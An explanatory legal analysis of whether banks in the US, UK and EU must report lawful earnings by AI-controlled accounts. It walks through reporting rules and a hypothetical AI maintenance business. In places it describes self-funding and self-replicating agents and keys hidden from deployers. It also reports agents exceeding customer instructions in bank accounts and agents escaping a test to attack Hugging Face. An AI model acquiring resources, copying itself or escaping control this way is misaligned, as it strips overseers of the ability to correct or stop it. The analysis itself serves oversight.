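# Does money earned lawfully by an AI have to be reported as suspicious activity?

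## What does suspicious-activity reporting cover, and what is lawful earning by an AI?

Suspicious-activity reporting is the system through which banks and other financial firms confidentially tell the state about transactions they suspect are linked to crime. In the United States the document is called a suspicious activity report (SAR); many other countries call it a suspicious transaction report. It goes to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which in the US is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Legislators wrote the rules with human criminals in mind, but since about 2024 developers have been giving AI systems their own wallets. A few of those systems now offer services for money and are meant to pay their running costs from their earnings. The international standard ties the duty to report to crime and terrorism, so on its face the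 duty does not cover income from lawful work, even if the bank believes that no human has any control over the account.

### Money laundering and the duty to report

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it as if it were ordinary income. A drug dealer might pay cash into a restaurant's account as takings (placement), pass it through companies in several countries (layering) and then buy a flat with it (integration). Laundering ordinarily requires an earlier crime that produced the money, called the predicate offence, which in this example is the drug dealing.

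Governments require banks to watch for such money because banks see it move and police rarely do. The US Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress made laundering a separate crime in 1986, and in 1992 it gave the Treasury power to require reports of suspicious transactions. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose standards most countries have since written into their own law. After the attacks of September 2001, FATF extended those standards to terrorist financing, which differs from laundering in that the money may come from a lawful source and the crime lies in what it will pay for.

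The duty to file suspicious-activity reports falls on reporting institutions, mostly firms that hold or move money for other people, such as banks, securities brokers, money transmitters, casinos and, in most large economies, crypto exchanges. Many countries also require lawyers, accountants and estate agents to file reports for some kinds of work. Ordinary buyers and sellers generally don't have this duty. A cloud-computing company, for instance, has no general duty to report a customer who pays from an odd account.

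A bank's process usually begins with monitoring software that flags a payment or pattern of payments. An analyst reviews the account, and a compliance officer decides whether the suspicion meets the trigger (the legal condition that makes a transaction reportable). If it does, the bank sends the FIU a written account of what it saw. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer. The FIU compares the report with others it holds and with police, tax or company records, and passes anything useful to investigators or to an FIU abroad. FinCEN also lets many law-enforcement agencies search its database directly. A report is not an accusation, and many lead to no further action. Under FATF's standards, an FIU's work covers money laundering, its predicate offences and terrorist financing, so a report about any other concern would go to an office with no clear mandate to act on it.

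FATF's Recommendation 20 sets out the core rule that a financial institution must promptly report to the FIU if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of criminal activity or relate to terrorist financing. Both grounds concern the source or purpose of the money, not who or what decides to move it. National laws can go further. The US rule, for example, also covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose. Separate rules require banks to identify their customers and, if a customer is a company, its beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it.

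### Accounts that an AI controls

An AI-controlled account is a bank account or crypto wallet whose transactions an AI system decides without a person approving or directing them. A standing order does not count, since a person fixed its terms in advance. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce between AI agents, uses a similar definition. Its "autonomous financial agent" runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and carries out transactions on its own without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges or other agents. The definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and tools that wait for a human to confirm a transaction.

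They also grade autonomy from Level 0, where the software only advises, through supervised and delegated use, to Level 3, where it manages a whole financial operation and no human reviews individual transactions. Even at Level 3, people set the goals and constraints, so the scale doesn't cover an AI that answers to nobody.

Lawful accumulation is earning and keeping money through activity that would be legal if a person did it. The definition refers to a person because an AI has no legal personality. "Lawful" therefore describes the activity and leaves open who owns the proceeds.

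The concern about money an AI earns honestly is what it can buy. An AI process normally stops when somebody stops paying for the computer it runs on. With its own income, it could rent computing power, run more copies, buy data and software services, and hire people for things software cannot do, such as collecting a parcel or showing a face to a camera. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on the feasibility of such systems, describes an agent whose customers pay into a crypto wallet it controls. The agent uses that money to pay for computing, storage, access to AI models and transaction fees, and keeps a reserve against bad months. It can sustain itself this way only while expected revenue covers operating costs. In the paper's account of replication, each copy has its own wallet and keeps its own revenue. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that all the components exist separately and that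 their combination is an "emerging possibility" and no longer pure speculation.

A more openly speculative paper, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), considers agents that keep earning after their owners die. On a blockchain (a shared ledger maintained by many independent computers), an agent that runs out of money only goes dormant, and anyone can restart it by sending it a small amount of money.

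For people who worry about losing control of AI systems, income is a measurable early sign, and a bank is one of the few institutions in a position to notice it. A fair objection is that an agent harms nobody just by having money, most agents that handle money will do so for a human who wants them to, and flagging all of them would make the rare case that matters harder to find. The strength of this objection depends partly on how many such agents there are and how much they earn, and there is little evidence on either.

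### What exists so far

The commercial products keep a human customer involved. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, has offered developers a toolkit called AgentKit for giving AI agents wallets since 2024. Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, reported that on 11 June 2026 Coinbase launched a separate account that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade and pay for things. The user connects an existing Coinbase account and sets a spending limit. The agent can draw on the user's main balance or be confined to an isolated portfolio, and the user chooses how much it does on its own, from making a single recommendation to running a strategy. Each agent therefore acts for a customer of a firm that already has to file suspicious-activity reports.

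Coinbase also created x402, a standard for payments between machines. When an agent requests a web resource that costs money, the server replies with a machine-readable payment demand. The agent pays, usually in a stablecoin (a crypto token that tracks a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request. No login or subscription is necessary. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the traffic and reject enthusiasts' claim that hundreds of millions of x402 payments prove an economy of agents has arrived. They found that an interested party can manufacture payments almost for free, because the intermediary that processes them covers the network fee. They also found that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the blockchain whether a person or an AI sent the money.

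On 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen, a 21-year-old developer, announced on X that he had built the first AI that "earns its existence" and copies itself without a human. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the system, called Automaton, starts with a crypto wallet and must pay all its costs from it. It can build products, launch websites and serve paying customers. If it makes a profit, it can create a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet; if its balance reaches zero, it stops. In the project's code repository, Wen defines an automaton as a "sovereign AI agent with write access to the real world" that needs no human operator.

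These are the developer's own claims. Neither Pplware nor Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* gives any figure for what an Automaton has earned, and there is no independent evidence that one has covered its own costs. Cryptoast reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that lengthening the distance between humans and what an AI does is bad for the world, and that the supposedly sovereign agents run on models operated by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that supplies the model can withdraw it, which limits how independent such an agent can be. Wen also wrote in his updates that he was buying more servers for the project's cloud service, so a human was paying for part of the infrastructure.

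Smaller cases are better documented. In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted about an email from an AI agent "about 12 days old" that was looking for freelance work to pay for its use of a language model. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes writing to the same agent and buying an article from it. The $8 fee is a small example of lawful earning. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, which since 2024 has run agents with their own wallets and social-media accounts. These agents issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. Researchers who followed the system recorded survival, extinction and opportunistic exploitation of the platform's rules. Income from issuing tokens is a less clear example of honest trade than a fee for work done.

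The most careful overview is *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research group. It lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised computing. Ordinary features of crypto contribute to this danger, since transfers are irreversible and anybody can open an account and move funds without registration or identification. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* explains that nobody, including its author, can recall a program once it is on a blockchain. To halt one in 2016, a fund called The DAO, the Ethereum community had to split the network. The paper also explains that sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, can let an agent generate its own cryptographic keys and keep them where even the person who deployed it cannot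 extract them or sign in its place. The result is a self-hosted wallet, one whose keys the holder keeps directly, so there is no intermediary firm to file a report.

Allen and colleagues judge that AI and crypto are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. They treat which threats are realistic as an open research question and do not claim that such agents are operating now. Another IC3 paper covered more than 1,900 projects. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, most platforms that advertise AI agents for crypto showed no clear evidence of autonomous trading, although their tokens had a combined valuation above $3 billion. The technical components for an AI with its own income are available, but there are no documented cases of one earning a meaningful sum by honest work.

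### Banks and prosecutors in late 2026

Conventional banks have so far treated AI agents as a security problem. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry figures warned at a conference in June 2026 that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. By October, several large US banks were blocking such software. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, citing Reuters and Axios, names Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the institutions dealing with agents inside customer accounts. Some agents had apparently tried to do more than the customer had asked. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can give approved providers limited access to their information.

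The scale looks modest. Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents on its systems, there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, who receives a daily count of blocked attempts, called the number small. Many of the agents got in because customers had shared their passwords. In a Reuters story published by NDTV as *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts*, a person in the industry said that a bank cannot class a transaction as unauthorised when the customer shared the login.

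The banks are keeping outside software away from a human customer's money, which is a different situation from an AI having its own earnings. The same controls might also catch an AI that ran its own business through a bank's website, but the bank would respond by blocking it, which does not involve reporting anything to the state. It is unknown whether any bank also filed SARs on these agents, and a bank that had could not say so because the reports are confidential.

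In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By November, some U.S. banks were tightening controls on the agents they run themselves. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story of 23 November, describes limits on how long an internal agent may keep working, which credentials it holds and which systems it can reach. It also describes plans to keep operations going if staff have to shut an agent down.

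Five days earlier Kris Mayes, the attorney general of Arizona, had announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV reported that she declined to name the other companies or the Arizona banks her office had contacted. A criminal investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) notes that nobody has published what the agents did inside the banks or whether they affected any customer. HeadTopics' *U.S. Banks Tighten AI Agent Security Following OpenAI Outages*, an aggregator's version of the 23 November story, says that no bank had been affected by incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, but this is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Mayes's wording. Until details appear, the Arizona case is evidence of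 little beyond official alarm. It also concerns alleged intrusion, which is itself a crime, so it doesn't show how the law treats an AI that earns money without breaking into anything.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI sells software maintenance. It fixes bugs and installs security updates for 25 small companies, which together pay it $40,000 a month, or $1,600 each on average. It spends $28,000 (70%) on cloud computing and keeps $12,000. Over a year its balance grows by $144,000, enough to pay for about five months of computing without any income. The clients are real and receive what they paid for. Each month, the bank sees 25 payments come in, one large bill go out and the balance rise.

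In version A, a human owner supervises the business. She opened the account in her own name, and she sets the AI's goals, reviews the books and can shut the operation down. This roughly matches the delegated level on Mao and colleagues' scale and the arrangement Coinbase sells. The money belongs to her, and the bank knows she is its customer.

In version B, the signatory is a real person who exercises no control over the account. He passed the identity checks and signed the forms, perhaps for a fee or for a project he later lost interest in, and he has not looked at the account since. The AI decides which clients to take, what to charge and where the money goes. The name in the bank's file is real but misleading, because he does not run the account.

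In version C no human controls the AI, and the identity on file is false or borrowed, perhaps from someone who has never heard of the business. Opening the account this way may well have broken the law, but the 25 clients are still paying for maintenance they ordered and received. The monthly payments look the same as in version A, so a bank that monitored only transactions could not tell the two apart.

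## Must a US bank report lawful earnings it believes an AI controls?

A US bank does not have to report an account merely because it believes an AI controls it. The duty to report applies to suspicious transactions, and a client's payment for work is not usually suspicious, even if an AI did the work. The bank may still have to report if money moves in ways that do not fit what it knows about the customer and it cannot find out why. In that situation, the rule does not expressly require the bank to suspect a crime. Some official texts suggest that the rule implies this requirement, and others suggest that it does not.

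### The statute and the bank rule

Section 5318(g)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* allows the Treasury Secretary to require financial institutions and their staff to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". The provision does not itself require banks to report anything, and it does not define "suspicious". The Secretary has delegated this power to the director of FinCEN, who sets the details by regulation.

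For banks the regulation is 31 CFR 1020.320. The text in force in August 2026 appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It opens by repeating the statute's phrase about a possible violation and then gives the conditions. A bank must report a transaction if someone conducts or attempts it through the bank, if it involves at least $5,000, alone or together with related transactions, and if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that it fits one of three descriptions, or limbs:

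- Illegal funds: the transaction involves money from illegal activity, or its purpose is to disguise such money, as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a federal reporting requirement.
- Evasion: someone designed the transaction to get around the requirements of the BSA.
- Unexplained transaction: it has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or is out of character for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts it has.

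The bank normally has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

All three grounds for reporting require a transaction. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), which created the rule, defines the word broadly enough to include deposits, withdrawals, transfers, loans and almost any other payment through a bank. Keeping money in an account is not a transaction, and neither is having an AI run the account. In the software-maintenance example, the bank could have to report the payments that produced the growing balance, but not the balance itself.

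The $5,000 threshold would exclude the $8 that Bronsdon paid an agent for an article, but not a business that covers its own costs. A single client's payment of about $1,600 is below the threshold, but FinCEN added the wording on related transactions so that smaller sums could be counted together, and four of these payments total about $6,400. The monthly cloud bill of $28,000 is above the threshold on its own.

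Some banks objected in 1995 to the words "reason to suspect". FinCEN kept them to build due diligence into the reporting duty, so a bank cannot avoid reporting by failing to look into a transaction. But the bank must have reason to suspect that one of the grounds for reporting applies. It can be certain that software chose a payment without having any reason to suspect this.

Lawful maintenance income does not meet the illegal-funds test, because no crime produced it. The regulation also covers hiding the "control" of funds, but only funds that came from illegal activity, so using somebody else's name to hide an AI's control of lawful income doesn't meet the test either. The evasion test covers conduct such as structuring, in which a customer splits cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Clients who pay ordinary invoices electronically are not doing that.

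### What counts as unexplained

A bank is therefore most likely to have to report lawful earnings under the rule on unexplained transactions. That rule covers transactions that have no apparent purpose or are out of character for the customer, unless there is a reasonable explanation.

Selling software maintenance is a business, and each client who buys it has an ordinary reason to pay. The rule's wording concerns the purpose of the transaction, so it doesn't matter that software did the work. The client has a purpose in paying even if an AI has no legal personality and so cannot carry on a business or have a business purpose. On its natural reading, the phrase also covers only transactions that lack both a business purpose and any other apparent lawful purpose.

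A bank can see from the supplier's name that the cloud bill pays for the means of doing the work. Some other outgoing payments would be harder to explain. If the AI sent $6,000 to a crypto exchange to fund a wallet for a copy of itself, as Automaton's design allows, the bank could not tell the purpose from the payment. In 1996, FinCEN gave several examples of activity that calls for careful judgement, including an account that repeatedly holds money from several sources for a short time with no clear commercial reason. An AI that moved its reserve among several accounts might produce the same pattern.

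The out-of-character test applies to a transaction that is "not the sort in which the particular customer would normally be expected to engage". The bank forms its expectations through its current duties, which include understanding the customer relationship, developing a risk profile and monitoring for suspicious transactions (National Law Review, *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, 2026).

Suppose the signatory in version B opened his account as a freelance web designer and told the bank to expect about $3,000 a month. An AI then takes over, and the account receives $40,000 from 25 companies. The bank did not expect such payments from him, and its monitoring software would probably flag them. If he had originally described the account as a maintenance business's with 25 clients, the same payments would match his profile. The test detects a change in behaviour, which an AI taking over an account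 may or may not cause. If an AI had run the account from the first day, its activity would have set the pattern the bank used to judge later payments.

Two phrases that FinCEN removed from its 1995 draft would have made it easier to cover AI-controlled accounts. The draft included any transaction that departed from "the normal methods of financial commerce", and it let a bank compare a customer with others in the same "class of customer". A bank might therefore have reasoned that small software contractors do not normally take on clients and buy computing at every hour of the night. FinCEN deleted the first phrase because it gave banks too little guidance and because the words on business purpose already covered anything relevant in it. It deleted the second because banks might have compared groups of people by their personal characteristics. Under the final rule, a bank compares a customer's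 transactions only with what it expects of that customer.

The regulation does not define "reasonable explanation." The bank must examine the available facts, including the background and possible purpose of the transaction, and FinCEN's commentary allows it to rely on what it knows about the customer. Knowing that an AI runs the business would explain things such as activity at all hours or a computing bill far too large for one freelancer. Learning about the AI could therefore make a transaction less likely to require a report.

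A compliance officer might object that attributing the earnings to an AI raises a new question, because she still doesn't know who benefits from the money. Her doubt matters much more if an explanation has to reassure the bank that nothing unlawful is happening than if it only has to make sense of the payments. FinCEN wrote of explanations that remove a transaction "from the suspicious category", which suggests that some reassurance is necessary, but it did not say how much.

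### The wording for money services businesses

Money transmitters and similar firms follow a different regulation, 31 CFR 1022.320. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets a lower threshold of $2,000, which two of the $1,600 payments together would exceed. It also expressly directs firms to consider whether a transaction is part of a suspicious pattern, and it adds a reporting category for transactions that use the firm to facilitate criminal activity.

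The rule for money services businesses covers smaller sums than the rule for banks, but it has no out-of-character test. A transaction must serve no business or apparent lawful purpose, and the firm must know of no reasonable explanation for it. For an AI with real clients, this is the most important difference, and it makes the rule narrower than the one for banks. If version B's account were at a money transmitter, a sudden change in the signatory's income would not be enough on its own to require a report, though it could lead the firm to look more closely and find a transaction with no purpose it could identify.

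### Does the bank have to suspect an offence?

On the broad reading, the unexplained-transaction limb applies even if the bank suspects no offence, so the bank must report a payment that has no apparent purpose or is out of character if it can find no reasonable explanation. The wording supports this reading, since the other limbs mention illegal activity or evasion and this one does not. This limb would also add little to the others if it applied only where the bank already suspected a violation.

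The rule's drafting history supports this too. Several of the banks and trade groups that commented on the draft did not want to report transactions they could not definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN kept that part of the rule anyway. It explained that laundering consists of apparently lawful steps, such as opening accounts and wiring money, and that a skilled launderer divides the money among several institutions so that none of them sees the whole scheme. If banks had to identify an offence before reporting, they would miss much of what the reporting system is meant to find.

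The narrow reading starts from the limits of FinCEN's power. Congress authorised it to require reports of suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation", and a regulation cannot go further than its statute. An odd payment that is relevant to no violation would therefore be outside the statute, even if the limb appears to cover it. In its 1996 justification, FinCEN also said it wanted reports of transactions so far from normal practice that they should "raise suspicions of possible illegality".

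The best evidence for the narrow reading comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The OCC's draft of its parallel rule, 12 CFR 21.11, would have made banks report transactions that were suspicious "for any reason". About a third of the 33 commenters asked for a change, arguing that the phrase was too broad and made the rule's dollar thresholds meaningless. The OCC agreed and removed the phrase in *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures, Reports of Suspicious Activities* (1996), writing that banks now had to report "only transactions that a bank suspects involve money laundering or violate the BSA". It then defined that requirement by the three limbs, including the one on unexplained transactions.

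The current text, in eCFR's *Suspicious Activity Report*, keeps this arrangement. Its provision on unexplained transactions uses almost exactly FinCEN's wording, but it comes under a heading limited to potential money laundering and BSA violations. The OCC's web page *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Program* likewise summarises the duty as reporting suspected crimes, money laundering and BSA violations, and does not mention transactions that are merely unusual.

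A heading, a commentary and a web summary carry less weight than the operative words of a regulation, and the OCC was explaining its own rule, not FinCEN's. But the two agencies coordinated the wording of their rules in 1996 so that a single report would satisfy both. It would be strange if the same words required a national bank to report a transaction under one rule but not under the other.

A later part of the statute, section 5318(g)(5), offers some support for both readings. It directs the Treasury to create a simpler process for routine reports and to ensure that those reports relate to potential violations of law. In setting the standards, the Treasury must consider certain transfers "with little or no apparent economic or business purpose". Supporters of the broad reading can point out that Congress treated such transfers as a proper subject for reports. The passage fits the narrow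 reading slightly better, because Congress listed the transfers as part of a standard about potential violations.

The two readings are closer in practice than they first appear. Neither requires the bank to name an offence, and the OCC expressly told banks that they did not have to prove illegal conduct. The limb is most plausibly understood as treating an unexplained departure from normal behaviour as in itself a reason to suspect unlawful activity. That reason disappears once the bank learns that the explanation is lawful. A bank that has established that an AI sells maintenance to real clients can explain the clients' payments, so it has no duty to report them on either reading.

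The readings differ if the bank cannot explain a transfer but is confident that nobody is breaking the law. Such cases are probably rare, because it is hard to be confident about a transfer you don't understand. A court ruling or enforcement order that penalised a bank for failing to report such a transfer, when no offence was suspected, would be strong evidence for the broad reading.

The narrow reading may also protect an AI's earnings less than its supporters expect. "Any law or regulation" is broad, and an unsupervised business could easily break a tax or registration rule by accident. The bank would then have a possible violation to report, though not because an AI controls the earnings.

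### Voluntary reports

A bank may also file a SAR that the rule does not require. FinCEN added a sentence to the 1996 regulation to encourage this, giving as examples a transaction under $5,000 and a customer's use of a safe deposit box. A voluntary report has no dollar minimum, can cover a transaction outside the rule's three categories, and can concern a possible violation of any law, including state law.

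To use the voluntary provision, a bank must still believe that the transaction is relevant to a possible violation. The provision does not cover a bank that believes the AI's business is entirely lawful and only thinks the government ought to know about it. A bank with a real doubt, for instance about whether anyone declares the income for tax, could use it. Whether the law protects a bank that reports AI control without any such doubt is a separate question.

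### What the recent changes do to a bank's incentives

A bank that misses a reportable transaction may violate the BSA, but the rule provides no penalty for reporting a transaction that turns out to be harmless. A cautious bank therefore has an incentive to file on a customer who is merely unusual. Since 2025, regulators have been trying to reduce that incentive.

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions published answers to frequently asked questions about SARs, which they said changed no legal requirement. According to one answer, being at or near the $10,000 cash reporting level does not make a transaction reportable unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that somebody designed it to avoid the cash report. The law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) concludes more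 broadly that the duty arises only where a bank has some ground to suspect "unlawful activity". That is the narrow reading, but the official answer is about the evasion limb and does not settle what the unexplained-transaction limb means.

The agencies also confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually do if it chooses to. Closing an alert about an AI-controlled account therefore takes less work once an analyst has found real invoices.

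The agencies also confirmed that a bank need not conduct a separate review of an account after filing a SAR on it. In 2000 FinCEN suggested filing a new report at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued, and people came to treat this as a requirement to keep reviewing the account. Under FinCEN's timetable for banks that still follow the suggestion, a bank that detects something on day 0 files on day 30 and again on day 150. An account run by an AI might always look odd, so the first report could have committed the bank to a long series of reports. Without that expectation, filing one report creates less work for the bank, which gives it slightly more reason to file.

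The Treasury said it wanted fewer reports of little use. In the press release, FinCEN (2025) quoted an official who promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and focus compliance work on the most significant threats. A report that an apparently honest software business has no human in charge would be an obvious candidate for low priority, unless the Treasury decided that such businesses were themselves a threat.

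In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, which include internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. The SAR rule is separate, so changing the program requirements would not alter its three limbs. But the program requirements influence which customers a bank examines and how seriously a supervisor treats a mistake.

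Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a July proposal by the Federal Reserve that matches the one FinCEN and the other banking agencies made in April. Banks would build FinCEN's national priorities into their risk assessments and concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. The Federal Reserve would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones. Failing to report one unusual but apparently harmless account would probably count as isolated, so a bank would have less reason to file a report just to protect itself.

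The effect could be the opposite if a bank classed AI-controlled accounts as high-risk and examined them more closely. The national priorities give it little reason to do so for lawful earnings, since FinCEN's 2021 list consists of crimes and security threats such as fraud, cybercrime and terrorist financing.

The proposal is not yet law. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026, according to the accounting firm BDO, and Morrison Foerster still described the changes as proposals on 26 October. There was no sign of a final rule by 1 December. K2 Integrity (2026), a compliance consultancy, says the rule as proposed would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version. On that timetable, it could not bind banks before December 2027.

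### The three versions of the maintenance business

In version A the bank has nothing to report, because the clients are paying for a service and the payments fit the business the owner described. If the AI suddenly doubled her income, the bank's software might flag the change, but she could explain over the phone that she uses an AI, and send the invoices.

In Version B, whether the bank must report depends on what the signatory told it and what he says when it contacts him. If the account has always looked like a maintenance business, the payments have a visible purpose and are what the bank would expect from him. It has no duty to report them, even if it later suspects that he leaves everything to software. If he opened the account as a web designer with a small income, the new payments are unusual for him and the bank needs an explanation. If he truthfully told the bank's analyst that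 an AI does the work and showed her the contracts, that would probably be enough, although she might then ask whether his original statements to the bank were true.

The account holder is more likely to have trouble if he hasn't looked at the account for months and can't explain the payments. The bank would then have to file a report, because it would have no reasonable explanation for the unexpected income. It would probably suspect that he had lent his account to a criminal, since money launderers also use accounts whose named holders know nothing about the money. The bank would report that suspicion to FinCEN, and its report might not mention AI.

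In version C, the bank should file a SAR once it discovers that the name on the file is invented or belongs to someone else, whether or not the person or thing behind it is honest. FinCEN wrote in 1996 that a SAR is appropriate when a customer provides information that the bank determines to be false. The evasion limb might also apply, because the BSA requires banks to identify their customers, but it is a strain to describe a client's ordinary payment for maintenance as "designed to evade" that requirement.

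The OCC's rule, as published in the eCFR, also requires a national bank to report transactions of $25,000 or more if it suspects that someone committed a federal crime in opening or using the account, even when it cannot identify a suspect. The business passes that amount in a single month. The bank has no duty to report until it discovers the deception or has reason to suspect it. Once the bank discovers the false name, the rule does not require it to find out whether a person or an AI was using the name.

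## Do other countries' reporting rules reach further?

Banks in the UK, the EU, Australia and Canada do not have to report lawful earnings just because an AI controls the money. Their rules go further than the American one in some respects. For example, the UK and the EU set no minimum amount, and Australia treats doubt about a customer's identity as reason enough to report. Australian law therefore comes closest to covering an AI that trades honestly under a false name. But most of these rules are narrower in that they have no separate category for transactions the bank cannot explain.

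### Suspicion of crime in the UK

In the UK, a bank employee who fails to report suspected laundering can go to prison. *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002) makes it an offence for a person to stay silent if he knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting, that "another person is engaged in money laundering". The information must have reached him through a business in the regulated sector, which includes banks. He normally tells his firm's nominated officer, who decides whether to report the matter to the UK's FIU, part of the National Crime Agency.

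Section 340 of the same Act defines the terms. Money laundering means dealing with criminal property in one of several ways, such as hiding it or helping someone else to keep it. Property is criminal if it represents a person's benefit from criminal conduct and the alleged launderer knows or suspects that it does. Criminal conduct is anything that is an offence in some part of the UK, or would be if it happened there. This covers far more than serious crime, but the money must still come from an offence. If a company pays $1,600 for software maintenance and gets the maintenance, the payment is not criminal property.

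The leading explanation of suspicion is *R v Da Silva*, a 2006 Court of Appeal judgment on an earlier laundering statute. Under that judgment, a person suspects something if he thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough. This is a low standard, but the relevant facts are those that make up laundering. A compliance officer who suspects that software runs an account still needs some ground for thinking that the money came from crime.

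She can also break the law without suspecting anything. The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002) describe the words "reasonable grounds" as a negligence test, so it is enough that the facts should have made her suspicious. When Parliament debated the offence, the attorney general commented that the authorities would use it only where somebody had planned or carried out laundering, according to the Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences*. But the Crown Prosecution Service changed its guidance in June 2021 and, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, will now consider a prosecution even without enough evidence that laundering took place or was planned.

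This could affect an honest AI. Suppose an account in a freelancer's name suddenly starts receiving $40,000 a month and nobody at the bank asks why. The employee who ignored it could in principle be prosecuted even if the money turns out to be an AI's lawful income, because she had reasonable grounds to suspect laundering at the time. British staff therefore have a strong personal reason to report when in doubt. But they no longer have those grounds once they have seen the contracts and spoken to the clients.

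The word "person" also leaves a gap. An AI is not a person in law, so if one with no human behind it moved stolen money, it is unclear who would be "engaged in" laundering. The definition of criminal property also depends on what the alleged offender knows or suspects, which is hard to apply to software. In practice the bank would probably suspect the thief, the account's signatory or whoever set the AI running. The drafters plainly did not have an AI customer in mind, but the gap matters little for lawful earnings.

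Parliament has kept another use of bank data separate from this duty. Since February 2026, a bank employee commits no offence under section 330 by not reporting a suspicion if the only grounds for it came from complying with an "eligibility verification notice", a demand for information under social security law. Banks supply that information under a separate statutory power. A government that wanted banks to look for AI-controlled accounts could also create a separate power for that, without changing the definition of laundering.

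### Suspicion of crime in the EU

The EU is replacing its members' separate rules with *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply from 10 July 2027. Until then, each country uses its own law under a 2015 directive. The directive requires a bank to report funds if it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are the proceeds of criminal activity or relate to terrorist financing.

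Article 69 of the Regulation keeps those three states of mind but applies them more widely. A bank must report "funds or activities", whatever the amount, that it suspects are "the proceeds of criminal activity" or "related to terrorist financing or criminal activity". The word "activities" is new. The American duty applies to transactions, so a growing balance is not reportable in itself. Under the Regulation's preamble, suspicions can concern behaviour and patterns as well as transactions, so a European bank could report the way somebody runs an account without singling out a payment.

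The words "related to ... criminal activity" also cover lawful money intended for a crime. The preamble gives the example of a customer who will use funds to buy illicit goods, even when nothing suggests the funds came from an illicit source. If the maintenance AI spent part of its $12,000 monthly surplus on stolen passwords, a bank that suspected this would have grounds to report it, even though the AI earned the money lawfully. This partly addresses the concern about what an AI might buy, but renting more computers or funding a copy of itself is not a crime, so the Regulation does not cover either.

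EU law defines crime more narrowly than UK law does. In the annotated text of the European Union's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024), "criminal activity" takes its main meaning from a 2018 directive, which broadly covers offences that can carry more than a year in prison, as well as a list of named crimes. Member states may adopt a broader definition. An AI that made money from a minor offence punishable only by a fine might therefore have reportable income in the UK but not under the EU's minimum definition.

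Article 69 could reach AI-controlled accounts more directly. It requires banks to report all suspicious transactions, including "suspicions arising from the inability to conduct customer due diligence", the checks on who a customer is and what the account is for. These checks also cover the natural persons on whose behalf or for whose benefit a transaction is conducted. If a bank concluded that no human was behind an account, it either could not complete the checks or could complete them only by recording that it had found nobody.

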